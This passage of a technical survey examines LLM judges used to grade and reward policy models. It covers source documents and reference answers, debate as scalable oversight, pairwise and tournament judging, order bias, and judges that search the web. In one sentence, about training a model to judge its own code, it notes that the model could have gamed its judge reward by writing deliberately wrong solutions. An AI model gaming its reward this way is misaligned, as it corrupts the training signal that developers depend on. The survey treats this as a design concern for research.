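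A judge may also fail to use a source that it has. The source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents, and from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogue. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 2,000 response pairs in which the judge always gets the relevant context. The best of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's o1, consistently picked the better response in only 55.3% of cases. More compute at judging time sometimes lowered performance. Because the benchmark never tests judges without the context, it can't measure how much the context helps, but it does show that judges can still make many errors when they have it.

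One of the most striking results in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* depends on how the researchers counted detected errors. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge on a larger RAGTruth sample with 562 marked errors. When a small language model decided whether each complaint pointed at a marked error, the judge found 366 errors without the source and 514 with it. Under a stricter rule, based on whether the judge's quotation overlapped with the marked text, it found 95% without the source and 92% with it. The stricter rule arguably gives too much credit to a judge that quotes nearly everything when it lacks the source. Still, no person checked the small model's decisions, and Kumar and colleagues sensibly base their main claim on the LLM-AggreFact labels and the RAGTruth F1 scores, which don't depend on this matching.

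Their predictions also had mixed results. They wrote down 83 testable clauses before the relevant runs, although only in a private repository with no outside timestamp. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met their numerical threshold and 50 went in the predicted direction. The basic gap between blind and informed judges held up. Many of the failures were predictions of effect size. When they used information theory to predict which individual answers the source would help with, the correlations were close to zero. The theory explains why missing evidence limits a judge, but developers can't yet use it to predict how much a particular document will help.

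### A stronger judge or a better-informed one

Both studies also let us compare the benefit of giving a judge the material with the benefit of using a stronger judge. In the table below, the weaker and stronger judges are Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro for the first two benchmarks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 for RAGTruth. On Vibe-Eval, the informed judges have all three kinds of material.

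| Benchmark | Weaker, blind | Stronger, blind | Weaker, informed | Stronger, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (accuracy) | 82.1% | 88.1% | 88.0% | 94.4% |
| Vibe-Eval (correlation) | 0.280 | 0.275 | 0.578 | 0.638 |
| RAGTruth (F1) | 0.193 | 0.217 | 0.336 | 0.476 |

On RewardBench, the guidelines and the better model each added about six points, and using both added about twelve. On the other two benchmarks, the better model barely helped when the judge had no evidence, but helped considerably more when it did. This makes sense because a judge can't check an answer against a document it doesn't have. A developer who compares judges without giving them evidence may therefore wrongly conclude that the expensive one isn't worth buying.

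Giving a judge evidence can also cost less than switching to a more expensive model. If the prompt and response take 500 tokens and the judge writes 200, then at the list prices in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Gemini 2.5 Flash could read more than 20,000 tokens of source before its call cost as much as a call to Opus without the source.

However, results from three judges don't establish how well a better blind judge might do. Their blind scores on LLM-AggreFact are within 0.022 of each other, which Kumar and colleagues describe as a plateau over a narrow range, not a bound. A later model that remembers more of the underlying facts could do better without the document, at least where the facts are public. These figures also don't measure the effect of longer reasoning, because switching to a stronger model changes the judge's knowledge, skill and habits all at once.

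### When extra material misleads the judge

An irrelevant source can make a judge flag more correct text as wrong. Kumar and colleagues replaced the true source with one of similar length that belonged to a different question. On RAGTruth, the judge then made 20.9 false accusations per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 when it judged blind and 7.5 with the true source. It also caught more of the real errors than it had blind (76% against 61%, by the lenient count), apparently because it was flagging much more text. For the question about the Carnegie library in Ohio, a judge given the history of a library in another town would find no support for anything in the response, and might reject the right date along with the wrong one.

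Irrelevant documents did much less harm when the true source was also included. Mixing the source with ten irrelevant ones lowered recall, the share of real errors found, by 5 points.

A correct reference answer can also make a judge less accurate. FRANK includes a human-written summary of each article, and many evaluation pipelines already have something similar. Gemini 2.5 Flash's balanced accuracy was 0.769 with the article alone but 0.618 with both the article and the reference summary. The share of sound sentences it wrongly flagged rose from 31% to 70%, which erased 82% of the precision gained from the article. With only the reference summary, the judge scored 0.552, slightly worse than with neither text. Two repeat runs of the conditions that included the reference gave nearly the same results.

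The likely reason is that a news article has many acceptable summaries, so the reference can leave out a point that the article supports. The judge then rejects a sentence making that point because it finds no support in the reference. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge relies on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than finding the right passage in a long one, but they didn't test this explanation.

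References worked much better on HaluEval QA, where each question has one correct answer. The judge scored 0.645 with the question and the response alone, 0.852 with a supporting passage, and 0.919 with the reference answer in place of the passage. Giving the judge both the passage and the reference raised the score by about 0.05 over the passage alone. Some of the gain from references comes from something close to string matching, since a correct response repeats the reference. But the judge also caught slightly more of the false answers with the reference (88.2%) than with the passage (85.0%).

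So a reference helps when it gives the only right answer, but can hurt when it is one of many good responses. For the library question, "1913, Andrew Carnegie" would be an excellent reference. If the user had asked for a short history of the library, a judge given one good history as the reference could mark down a response for including true details missing from that history.

Even seeing the user's question can make a judge perform worse. On HaluEval QA, the blind judge scored 0.790 without the question and 0.645 with it, because seeing the question raised the share of correct answers it rejected from 20% to 54%. Perhaps the question prompted the judge to produce its own answer, which it then treated as a reference. The prompts also differed in wording, so it isn't certain that the question caused the drop.

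### References from people and from the judge itself

*No Free Labels* (2025) examines what happens when the judge doesn't know the answer. The researchers started with MT-Bench, a widely used set of conversation questions, and corrected its many incorrect reference answers. They then added 160 new questions about business and finance, with reference answers written by experts. People labelled 1,200 model responses as correct or incorrect. Each judge graded the responses with no reference, a reference the judge had written itself, a human-written one, or a wrong one.

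Without a human-written reference, a judge's agreement with people depended heavily on whether it could answer the question. Human-written references raised agreement overall, but references written by the judge raised it only on questions the judge could already answer. If the judge knows most of the answers in a benchmark, its average agreement can hide that its verdicts are least reliable on the hardest questions, where developers most need them.

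This comparison is close to a test of reasoning against information. A judge that writes its own reference does extra work on the question but learns nothing from outside, while a person's answer can contain something the judge didn't know. The self-written reference failed in exactly the cases where the judge didn't know the answer. However, the experiment did not match the two conditions for cost, and the judge could perhaps have found some of the answers with more time.

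Human-written references also reduced the judges' preference for their own responses, whereas Zhou and colleagues found no improvement in that bias. *No Free Labels* measured correctness, which depends less on taste than the general quality ratings on Vibe-Eval, but this may not fully explain the different results.

In the tests with wrong references, the judges were told that the reference was always correct. GPT-4o still overruled the reference several times, which no other judge did. In one case, the reference had swapped the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account, and GPT-4o detected the mistake and marked the response correct. Overruling the reference is useful when it contains errors, but it could lead to wrong grades when the reference is right and the judge is confidently wrong.

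The people labelling responses for *No Free Labels* had to grade them as if the reference were correct, and to note any mistakes in it separately. The human-written reference therefore gave the judge the same standard the labellers had used, much as on Vibe-Eval. A developer with trustworthy references wants the judge to apply that standard, but the measured agreement is a weaker guide to whether a judge with other kinds of evidence would recognize a correct answer.

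### Judges with and without the article in debate research

Researchers studying debate made this comparison before "privileged information" became a term for graders. In debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Researchers hope people could use debate to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Early experiments created a gap between debaters and judge by letting only the debaters read an article.

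Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), extended this from one reading-comprehension dataset to nine tasks, three of which involved a hidden text. The judge chose between two answers to a question, with no help, after a debate in which the debaters could quote verified passages, or with access to the whole article. The judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

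All four judges did best when they could read the article. Debate usually came second, ahead of judging without help, though the weakest judge gained nothing from it. On tasks with no hidden text, such as mathematics and general knowledge, debate helped little or not at all compared with letting the judge answer alone. This suggests that much of the value of debate in these experiments came from the quotations, which showed the judge part of the article. In practice, the relevant material may be too long or too technical for the judge to read, which is partly why researchers study debate.

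Kenton and colleagues also asked the judge to reason step by step before deciding. This either lowered accuracy or made no significant difference. They suspect that weaker judges relied on their own reasoning and ignored better arguments from the debaters. These judges date from before models were trained to reason at length, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

### More evidence against more reasoning

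No published experiment seems to compare a judge given more reasoning but no extra evidence with a judge given more evidence, using the same amount of compute for both. Zhang and colleagues did half of what this test would need by measuring accuracy against token use for judges with reasoning on and off, but they did not vary the information the judges received.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* includes a small experiment that comes closest to the missing test, using the same 500 pairs from HaluEval QA. Showing the judge the supporting passage raised its balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.852. Kumar and colleagues then asked it to restate the passage before giving its verdict, which changed the score by only 0.006. When the judge had to restate a passage it hadn't been shown, its score fell from 0.645 to 0.612, perhaps because it made up a source and checked the answer against that. On summaries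 of long documents, where showing the source had added only 0.011, restating it lowered the score by 0.035.

On questions of fact, showing the judge a passage helped far more than the extra writing did. But the extra writing was a fixed exercise, and a judge trained to reason could have used the same tokens better. The comparison also used only one judge. On long documents, the source helped so little that good reasoning about where to look might have helped more.

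A proper test would need at least four conditions: the judge with and without the extra information, each with short and long reasoning. It would also record the cost of each. The condition with both extra information and long reasoning matters because a judge may need to reason at length to use what it is shown. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* gives an example involving instructions. It used an automatic search to find better prompts for judging clinical notes, and ran each candidate with no reasoning and a limit of 1,024 tokens. Some prompts may therefore have scored badly only because the judge couldn't reason through them, and a document could look useless for the same reason.

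The result would also depend on how the test defined equal cost. Providers charge much less for the tokens a model reads than for the tokens it writes. At Gemini 2.5 Flash's list price, a 2,000-token document costs the same as 240 tokens of reasoning, so a judge that didn't see the document would get only about one more paragraph of reasoning for the same money.

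## Showing the judge other responses to the same prompt

When a policy writes several responses to one prompt, each response is evidence about the others. To use this evidence, the developer puts two or more responses in the judge's context. The judge looks for where they disagree, works out which response is right on each point, and returns a preference, a ranking or a score for each response.

For example, if two responses to the library question both name Carnegie but give different years, the judge can set the donor aside for now and reason about the year.

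### Why disagreement helps

Language models often miss a mistake in a text but can identify it when told where to look. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao et al.) cites this earlier finding as a reason to compare responses. Where two responses contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, so the judge knows which part to check. Often the second response only saves the judge work, like a hint that 23 divides 2,047, because the judge could have found the same thing itself. But a second response can also add outside facts if its rollout opened a page that the first rollout never found.

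A judge can also use agreement between responses to estimate how likely each is to be right, even if it knows nothing about the subject. Suppose each response is right 60% of the time, errors are independent, and a wrong response is equally likely to give any of ten wrong answers. Two responses then agree on the right answer 36% of the time and on the same wrong answer only 1.6% of the time. A response that matches the other is therefore right about 96% of the time, compared with about 38% for one that conflicts with it.

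The benefit shrinks when responses tend to make the same mistake. If there is only one tempting wrong answer, a match raises the chance of being right from 60% to just 69%, and if every rollout copies the same page, the chance stays at 60%. Rollouts from one policy are never fully independent, so the real benefit is smaller than in the first calculation.

Zhao and colleagues give an extreme example from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions to one problem, of which 124 gave the answer 1 and only one gave the correct answer, 601. Two solutions drawn at random would both have the answer 1 in 38% of cases and would include the correct solution in 1%. A judge that checked the solutions one at a time still found the correct one, giving it a score of 98% and no solution that answered 1 a score above 36%.

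### Comparing only the closest candidates

The system that Zhao and colleagues built compares solutions as its last step. Gemini 1.5 Pro writes 200 solutions to a question, then checks each promising one 50 times. In each check it rewrites the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, scans it for errors, and returns 1 or 0, and the average becomes the solution's score. If the three best solutions score within five percentage points of one another and give different final answers, the model compares them in pairs. It traces each disagreement to its source and decides which side is right. It repeats each comparison 100 times, and the solution that wins the most matchups is the system's answer.

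The table shows how many questions the system answered correctly. MATH is a set of competition problems, and LiveBench is a benchmark with regularly updated questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Most common answer | Scores only | Scores and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 460 | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 118 | 125 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 75 | 94 | 97 |
| AIME 2024 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

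On MATH, the scores alone did slightly worse than taking the most common answer. The three best solutions had an average score of nearly 90%, so the judge was accepting almost all of the top-scoring solutions and couldn't tell them apart. Comparing them directly fixed some of these cases. Comparing three finalists takes only 300 calls, while scoring takes thousands, so the extra compute probably doesn't explain the gain. However, each figure comes from a single run, and solving one more AIME question is very weak evidence of improvement.

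Larger pools of solutions also made verification easier, even though each extra wrong solution gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. To isolate this effect, Zhao and colleagues looked only at questions where at least one solution in the pool had the right final answer. With a fixed number of checks per solution, accuracy on these questions rose as the pool grew. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution that is also rigorous and clearly written, which makes it easier to verify. The judge scored each solution separately, so the result is not evidence for comparing them. A weaker judge might also lose more accuracy from the extra wrong solutions than it gained from the good ones.

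The researchers also built a small benchmark from hard cases left over from their experiments. Each entry has a correct and an incorrect response. A judge either scores one response by itself or sees both, with a guarantee that at least one is correct, and tries to pick the correct one. The two tasks can be compared by calculating how often a judge would pick correctly if it scored the two responses separately, chose the one it accepted, and tossed a coin when it gave both the same verdict. If the verdicts are independent, this accuracy is the average of the judge's scoring accuracy on correct responses and on incorrect ones.

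By that calculation, seeing both responses helped only one of the five models tested, the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which rose from 66% to 80%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview and the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash changed by a percentage point or less, and GPT-4o fell from 54% to 43%, which is worse than guessing. These are old models and unusually hard cases, but the results show that seeing two conflicting responses doesn't always make a judge more accurate.

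### Scoring responses alone or side by side

Later experiments found larger and more consistent gains. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate their own solutions from 1 to 10, either singly or in pairs. They used the same scale for both so that only the format would differ. Each model wrote 16 solutions per problem and submitted the one it judged best. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, GPT-OSS-20B solved 73.3% of problems with paired judging and 66.1% with single judging. The much smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 46.1% with paired judging and 39.4% with single judging. On a mathematics competition, paired judging raised the two models' scores by 10.0 and 6.7 points, respectively.

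The pairwise judge could make up to three times as many calls as the pointwise one, which might explain some of this. With a total of 64 calls for writing and judging together, Qwen3-4B-Instruct still averaged about 45% on the coding benchmarks with pairwise judging and 33% without it. The compute still isn't quite equal, since each pairwise call has two solutions to read.

An example from the experiment suggests why the format matters. On one problem, the pointwise judge gave 12 of the 16 solutions a perfect 10 and chose a program that was too slow for large inputs. When comparing solutions in pairs, the same model preferred one with a faster algorithm. The slow program passes the examples in the problem statement, so its flaw is easy to miss without a better program to compare it with.

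Some of this loss comes from how developers read the score. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, put two complete attempts at a task in one prompt and ask for a score for each. They then use the probabilities that the model assigns to every possible score, instead of only the score it prints:

R = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + … + p(20) × 20

In one example, two agents had to speed up a database query without changing its output. The first tested its new query against the original on the real database. The second never did, and its query failed the hidden test. A judge printing scores from 1 to 5 gave the two attempts the same score in 88 of 100 runs. With probability-weighted scores on the same scale, the ties disappeared and the judge ranked the correct attempt higher in 69 runs. With 20 levels, it did so in 77. A finer scale stops rounding from hiding a slight preference but,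 as the paper points out, gives the judge no new information about the attempts.

A developer whose pointwise judge gives everything a 10 could try finer scores before adding comparisons. Kwok and colleagues do not test this cleanly, because their AIME comparison includes no pointwise judge with finer scores. An ordinary pointwise judge reaches 83.3%, the pairwise method of Singh and colleagues 86.0%, and their own method, which combines pairs, finer scores and a different tournament, 90.0%. Kwok and colleagues' judge for agent tasks also reads the commands each agent ran and the output, so some of its success there comes from the process trace.

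Comparisons can improve a judge even if it never sees any after training. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes a judge that has to check each step of a process without a comparison. Adding pairs built from its ordinary training items to the training data raised its average F1 by 2.5 points, to 90.4. This is close to Vapnik's original arrangement, with the second response as the privileged information.

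The evidence for pairwise judging is mixed. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) reviews earlier work in which pairwise training did better than pointwise training for mathematical reasoning and for rating speech quality, but neither consistently won on Atari games. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) had language models score attempts at a simulated landing singly, rank them in groups, or compare them in pairs. When two attempts were nearly equal in value, every format was close to chance. Supporters of pairwise judging recommend it largely for responses that are hard to tell apart, so this result weakens their case. A comparison can reveal a difference that the judge would otherwise overlook or round away, but it can't help if the judge can't tell whether that difference makes a response better or worse.

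### Tournaments and whole-group judging

The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of responses. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with a pointwise one. Developers therefore borrow tournament formats from sport that need fewer comparisons.

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared five formats by training a travel-planning agent with each, using groups of eight rollouts. The win rate below is how often two other judges preferred the agent's output to a strong commercial model's, excluding ties. It was 16.4% before this training.

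| Format | Who meets whom | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | every response meets one reference response | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | responses with the same record meet | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | random draw, two losses eliminate | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | anchor round sets the draw, one loss eliminates | 32.5% |
| Round robin | every response meets every other | 32.9% |

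The anchor is the response the policy writes when it always takes its most probable next token. Comparing the other responses with the anchor gives a rough ranking, which the seeded format uses to keep the strongest responses apart in the early rounds. The seeded format came within half a point of the full round robin with half as many comparisons. The test used only 250 prompts, though, so the order of the formats in the middle of the table could easily change.

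With the seeded format, the agent eventually reached 41.8%, compared with 16.4% for one trained on pointwise scores. But the pairwise judge also read the agents' reasoning and tool calls, while the pointwise judge read only the final answers, so it's unclear how much of the gap came from comparison.

When the aim is to pick one winner, it makes sense to focus most of the comparisons on the leading candidates. Singh and colleagues first compare every solution with a few others, then pair solutions with similar results. On a set of coding problems, this reached 76.3%, compared with 72.5% for random pairings. Kwok and colleagues first arrange the attempts in a ring and compare each with its two neighbors, then compare every attempt with the few that did best.

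They tested this on 89 command-line tasks with 20 attempts at each. A single attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time. Singh and colleagues' tournament, at its largest budget, raised the success rate to 65.5%, the ring method to 67.1% and a full round robin to 67.4%. The three tournaments differ by less than two tasks, so using a tournament seems to matter much more than which one is used.

A listwise judge avoids the scheduling problem altogether. *RewardAnything* (2025) presents a model that scores and ranks all the candidates in one call, following principles that the developer writes in ordinary language. It can see that seven responses give one date and the eighth another, which no single pair would reveal. But it has to keep track of the whole group at once, and eight long research reports may be more than it can compare carefully. (Other systems use the differences within a group to write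 criteria, and then score each response against those.)

### Turning comparisons into rewards

Group-based training needs a number for each rollout. Pointwise scores provide one directly, but Zhang and colleagues found that as a policy improves, its responses become more alike and their scores bunch together, for instance between 0.8 and 0.9. Repeated scores of the same response varied about as much as scores of different responses. Algorithms that divide by the group's standard deviation then scale these small differences, including the noise, up to full-sized advantages. *RewardAnything*, by contrast, lists high variance as a strength of pointwise scores. High variance helps the policy learn only if it comes from differences between the responses rather than the judge's inconsistency.

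The simplest way to convert comparisons into numbers is to count wins. For a group of N responses in a round robin,

win rate of response i = wins of i / (N − 1)

Suppose the policy writes four responses to the library question. Response A gives 1913, names Carnegie as the donor and explains that the grant came two years earlier. B gives 1913 and Carnegie without the explanation. C gives 1911 and Carnegie, and D gives 1911 and names no donor. The judge prefers A to the other three, B to C and D, and C to D. The mean win rate is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.373.

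| Response | Wins | Win rate | Minus the mean | Divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.00 | +0.50 | +1.34 |
| B | 2 | 0.67 | +0.17 | +0.45 |
| C | 1 | 0.33 | −0.17 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 | 0.00 | −0.50 | −1.34 |

The last column is the advantage. An elimination tournament doesn't give every response the same number of matches, so Zhang and colleagues use the final rank instead, with 0 for the best response:

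r_i = 1 − rank_i / (N − 1)

This gives the same numbers for the four library responses. *ArenaFlow* (2026) starts from the same formula and then distributes the credit within each rollout.

Ranks throw away the size of each difference. A and B are both right, and the important gap is between B and C, but the reward drops by a third at every step. Singh and colleagues reduce this problem, when choosing a solution, by weighting each win by the difference between the two ratings. Apart from a minimum weight for close calls, a win by 9 to 3 counts six times as much as a win by 6 to 5. Kwok and colleagues turn the difference between two scores into a probability of winning, using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired contests:

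P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_i − R_j)))

Here they first rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1. Two responses with nearly equal scores then get about half a win each.

### Order effects and cycles

The order of the responses can sway a pairwise judge, so strict benchmarks count a verdict as correct only if the judge picks the better response in both orders. A judge that guesses at random scores 25% on this measure, and one that always picks the first response scores zero. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports these scores for a range of judges on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs. GPT-5 scored 84.9% and the paper's own 20-billion-parameter judge scored 64.3%, but one specially trained judge with 8 billion parameters scored 21.1%. On a second test, that judge scored 12.4%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, which is hard to explain unless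 it strongly favors one position.

The usual remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders and add the scores, as Zhang and colleagues do, but this doubles the number of comparisons. Kwok and colleagues run each comparison only once and arrange the attempts in a ring. Each attempt appears once in first position and once in second, so a general preference for either position cancels out on average. This balances only the opening round, and the order can still make the wrong response win a close match.

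A judge's preferences may also form a cycle. It might prefer A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because B is better organized, and C to A because C has more detail. If all three beat a fourth response, D, a round robin gives A, B and C win rates of 0.67 each, which is reasonable. In a knockout tournament, the winner depends on the draw, because whichever of the three meets D in the first round wins the final. For example, if A meets D, B beats C in the other match and then loses to A.

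Judges can be inconsistent in a similar way even on questions with a definite answer. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B had to decide which of eight mathematical answers were equivalent. It could judge the first equivalent to the second and the second to the third, but not the first to the third. The researchers reversed verdicts that conflicted with enough of the others. *FairJudge* (2026) addresses the problem in training by rewarding pairwise verdicts that match the order of separate reference scores. A judge whose preferences always followed one fixed set of scores could not produce a cycle, because if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, A must score higher than C.

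### When the majority is wrong

A judge that sees a whole group of responses may just choose the most common answer. That is often sensible, as the earlier calculation showed, but it would have failed on the AIME problem where 124 wrong solutions agreed. Showing one response for each distinct answer would stop the judge from favoring an answer because it is common, but would also discard the evidence that real agreement provides.

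Pairwise judging also removes the advantage wrong solutions get from outnumbering right ones. Suppose one of 16 solutions is right, and the judge prefers it in 70% of its comparisons. Its expected win rate is 0.70, while the wrong solutions are mostly compared with one another and average 0.49. Singh and colleagues report a similar case, a coding problem where the only correct solution among 16 ranked first in pairwise judging. When the solutions were scored separately, it got 8 out of 10 while a wrong one got 10.

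However, if the judge prefers the right solution only 40% of the time, the lone correct answer will usually lose. This is a risk when the judge is the same model as the policy, or a closely related model, because the judge may also accept the mistake that most rollouts made.

### Better than the others, but good enough?

A preference between two responses doesn't show whether either is good. If all four library responses gave the wrong date, 1911, the best-written one would still receive an advantage of +1.34, and training would reinforce the error. If all four were excellent, the weakest would still receive −1.34. A judge that scored only correctness would give every response an advantage of zero in both cases.

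Kwok and colleagues deliberately use this property. Early in training on mathematics, all the solutions in a group may be wrong, and a correctness reward then gives the policy no training signal. They add a preference score for the quality of the reasoning, with a weight of 0.1, to the rewards for a correct answer and proper format. The policy reached a given accuracy in about 10% fewer steps. The small weight keeps the preference score from outweighing correctness when some solutions are right. But in versions of the algorithm that divide by the standard deviation, the weight does not limit the preference score's influence in a group where all solutions are wrong and equally well formatted, because the division scales the score back up to full size.

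Another remedy is to show the judge two responses but ask it to rate each one on an absolute scale, so that it can fail both. Singh and colleagues trained a model to write code and judge pairs of its own solutions in this way. The judge earned a reward only if it rated a correct solution at least 0.8 or an incorrect one at most 0.2. Without that rule, it learned to give everything a middling score. The resulting model was 6.5 to 7.3 points better at choosing solutions on three coding benchmarks than a model trained to judge them one at a time.

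However, their training pairs always included at least one correct solution, because if both could be wrong, the model could have earned easy rewards as a judge by writing empty solutions that were obviously wrong. So the judge never practiced on pairs in which both solutions fail, where an absolute rating is most needed. Such practice would also do little for a library judge that doesn't know the opening date. If all eight rollouts give 1911, the judge has no disagreement to investigate and would have to look outside the group to find the mistake.

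## External search by the judge

A judge with a search tool can look outside the group, for example at the library's own history page. SAFE, a 2024 system, already used a language model with web search to verify individual facts in long responses, according to *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026).

### The search loop

Take the response that says the library opened in 1911 and that Carnegie paid for it. A searching judge might proceed like this:

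1. It splits the response into claims that it can check separately: the library opened in 1911, and Carnegie paid for it.
2. It chooses which claims to check. Here it checks both, but in a long report it would start with the claims that the conclusion depends on.
3. It writes a query, such as the library's name with the word "opened".
4. It reads the results. One page mentions Carnegie's grant of 1911 but not the opening.
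5. It records how the page bears on each claim. The page supports the claim about Carnegie and leaves the opening date unsettled.
6. It decides whether to stop. Since the date is still open, it searches again and finds a history page that gives 1913, which conflicts with the response.
7. It gives a verdict based on what it has recorded.

*Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes two ways to turn the record into a reward, both of which researchers have used to train policies on long factual answers. The first is based on the share of claims that are supported, with extra terms for detail and relevance so that the policy can't score well by writing very little. The second is all or nothing and penalizes any factual inconsistency. The 1911 answer has one supported claim out of two, so it would get half marks for precision under the first reward and fail under the second. Failing it seems right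 for such a short answer, but the second reward would also treat a long report with one wrong date like a report that is mostly invented.

You and colleagues write the general process as follows:

a_t ~ π(· | s_t)

o_t = Ω(a_t)

s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)

ŷ = g(s_T)

The state s_t is the information the judge has at step t, starting with the prompt and the response. The rule π picks the next action a_t, such as a query, and Ω returns the result o_t. The judge then uses u to update its state. When the judge stops at step T, g turns the final state into the verdict ŷ.

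The ordinary judge J(x, C) has a fixed context, whereas this judge changes its context during evaluation. A web page returned as o_t can add information about the correct verdict, which further reasoning about s_t cannot do. The definition also counts a critique from a second model as an observation, but a critique adds only information already stored in that model.

### Fixed searches and chosen searches

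The rule π can be a script. In their survey, You et al. distinguish judges that follow a prescribed sequence of checks, those that plan their checks after reading the response, and those that revise the plan as results come in. They define all three as agentic, so a developer can't tell from that word alone whether a judge can react to what it finds.

Badshah and colleagues test a fixed search procedure with judges of 4 to 14 billion parameters, which mark short answers to factual questions as right or wrong. The judge first marks each answer without searching. If its token probabilities show too much uncertainty, the system searches the web with the original question, adds the top three results to the prompt and runs the judge again. If the uncertainty is still too high, the system gives no verdict. The researchers use labelled examples to set the two uncertainty thresholds, aiming for an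 error rate below a chosen limit among the verdicts given.

With a limit of 20%, a Qwen3-8B judge working from memory could rule on only 7% of another Qwen3-8B model's answers to Natural Questions, but with search it could rule on 82%. When the answers came from the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, search raised the share from 22% to 47%. At a stricter limit of 5%, none of the judges could rule on more than 2% of answers to HotpotQA, even with search. HotpotQA questions need facts from more than one page, and a single search with the original question is a poor way to find them.

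A judge that chooses its next search could do better there. In *SAGE* (2025), an earlier system by the same three researchers, the judge summarizes what it found, considers whether that is enough, and refines the query. Ablations, which remove one part of a system at a time, indicated that both the retrieved evidence and this loop contributed to the gains. For the library question, a fixed search would stop even if all three pages it found were about the 1911 grant, while a judge that noticed the gap could search for the building's dedication.

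### Why checking can take less search than answering

Jason Wei used BrowseComp as an example of questions that are easier to check than to answer. Zeng, He and colleagues measured this difference in difficulty in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2026). One BrowseComp question asks for a video game released in 1992. The first game in its series appeared in a famous record book, the third inspired a "legacy sequel", and the fifth was the first with a Chinese dub. A model may have to work through many series to find the game, but once a game is proposed, it can look up each condition by name.

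The researchers gave the same open models the same search tool for both jobs and measured the average number of tool calls. GAIA, the other benchmark in the table, tests general assistants.

| Model | BrowseComp, answering | BrowseComp, checking | GAIA, answering | GAIA, checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-2507 | 32.4 | 11.3 | 9.7 | 7.9 |
| K2 | 27.8 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 75.3 | 18.0 | 17.4 | 10.6 |

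The judge here is the same model as the policy and has no better search engine. Its advantage is having the proposed answer, which it can use to choose what to search for. The saving is largest on the questions that are hardest to answer, and K2 saves almost nothing on GAIA.

The prompt instructs the judge to list the conditions in the question, search for evidence on each, and return the share that the search results confirm as the answer's score. The system then picks the answer with the highest score, or takes a vote weighted by the scores.

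Such a judge had a lot of room to improve accuracy on BrowseComp. GLM-4.5 found the right answer at least once in 32 attempts on 67% of the questions, but its most common answer was right on only 41%. Going from 16 attempts to 32 raised the accuracy of the most common answer from 35.7% to 40.8% and took about 560 more tool calls. Adding the judge raised accuracy from 35.7% to 45% with about 100 more calls. (The paper is inconsistent about how many attempts produced the second 35.7%.) The advantage held when the researchers counted tokens instead of calls. They used samples of about 100 questions to save money, but the result looks stable. On three separate samples, the highest-scoring of eight answers was right 39% of the time on average, compared with 31% for the most common answer.

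Checking the answers once produced most of the gain. In an experiment with eight answers per question, this raised GLM-4.5's accuracy from 30.6% to 39.0% and used about 50 extra calls. Pushing the judge to keep searching after its first verdict used another 99 calls without improving accuracy. Repeating the checks independently and averaging the scores raised accuracy to 42.0%, but used 164 more calls than the single check.

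Zeng and colleagues also built "Heavy" versions of the models, which combined longer searches, many parallel attempts and repeated checking. GLM-4.5 rose from 19% to 54% on BrowseComp, though much of the gain came from extra searching by the answering model. The best model at answering isn't necessarily the best judge. Tongyi DeepResearch, the strongest open model at answering, was poor at checking, so they used GLM-4.5 as its judge.

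On xbench-DeepSearch, another search benchmark, the judge raised accuracy with GLM-4.5 only from 67.6% to 68.0%. One of the benchmark's questions asks for the maximum context length of OpenAI's codex-1 agent on a given date, and confirming the answer, 192k tokens, takes about as much searching as finding it. The library question is similar, because a judge given the answer "1911" still has to find a page with the opening date, just as the policy did. In training, the judge does have one advantage, since it can check all eight rollouts against a single page that establishes the date.

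The scoring rule also gives partial credit to wrong answers. A game that meets three of four conditions gets 0.75, although it is just as wrong as a game that meets none. This does little harm when the system only has to rank the answers and the right one is among them, but using the score in training would reward the policy for near misses.

### Training a judge to search

The judges in these experiments search because a prompt or script makes them. In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) instead trained a judge to search. Their model, OpenRM, starts from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. It reads a question and two long answers, can search a copy of Wikipedia or a collection of research papers for evidence, and picks the better answer. If two searches find nothing useful, its prompt instructs it to stop searching and choose.

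Long answers with reliable preference labels are scarce, so the researchers generated them. A language model writes a question based on a document, then answers it once with the document and once without. The answer written with the document counts as the better one. This produced more than 27,000 training pairs without human labelling.

OpenRM then learns by reinforcement learning with the reward

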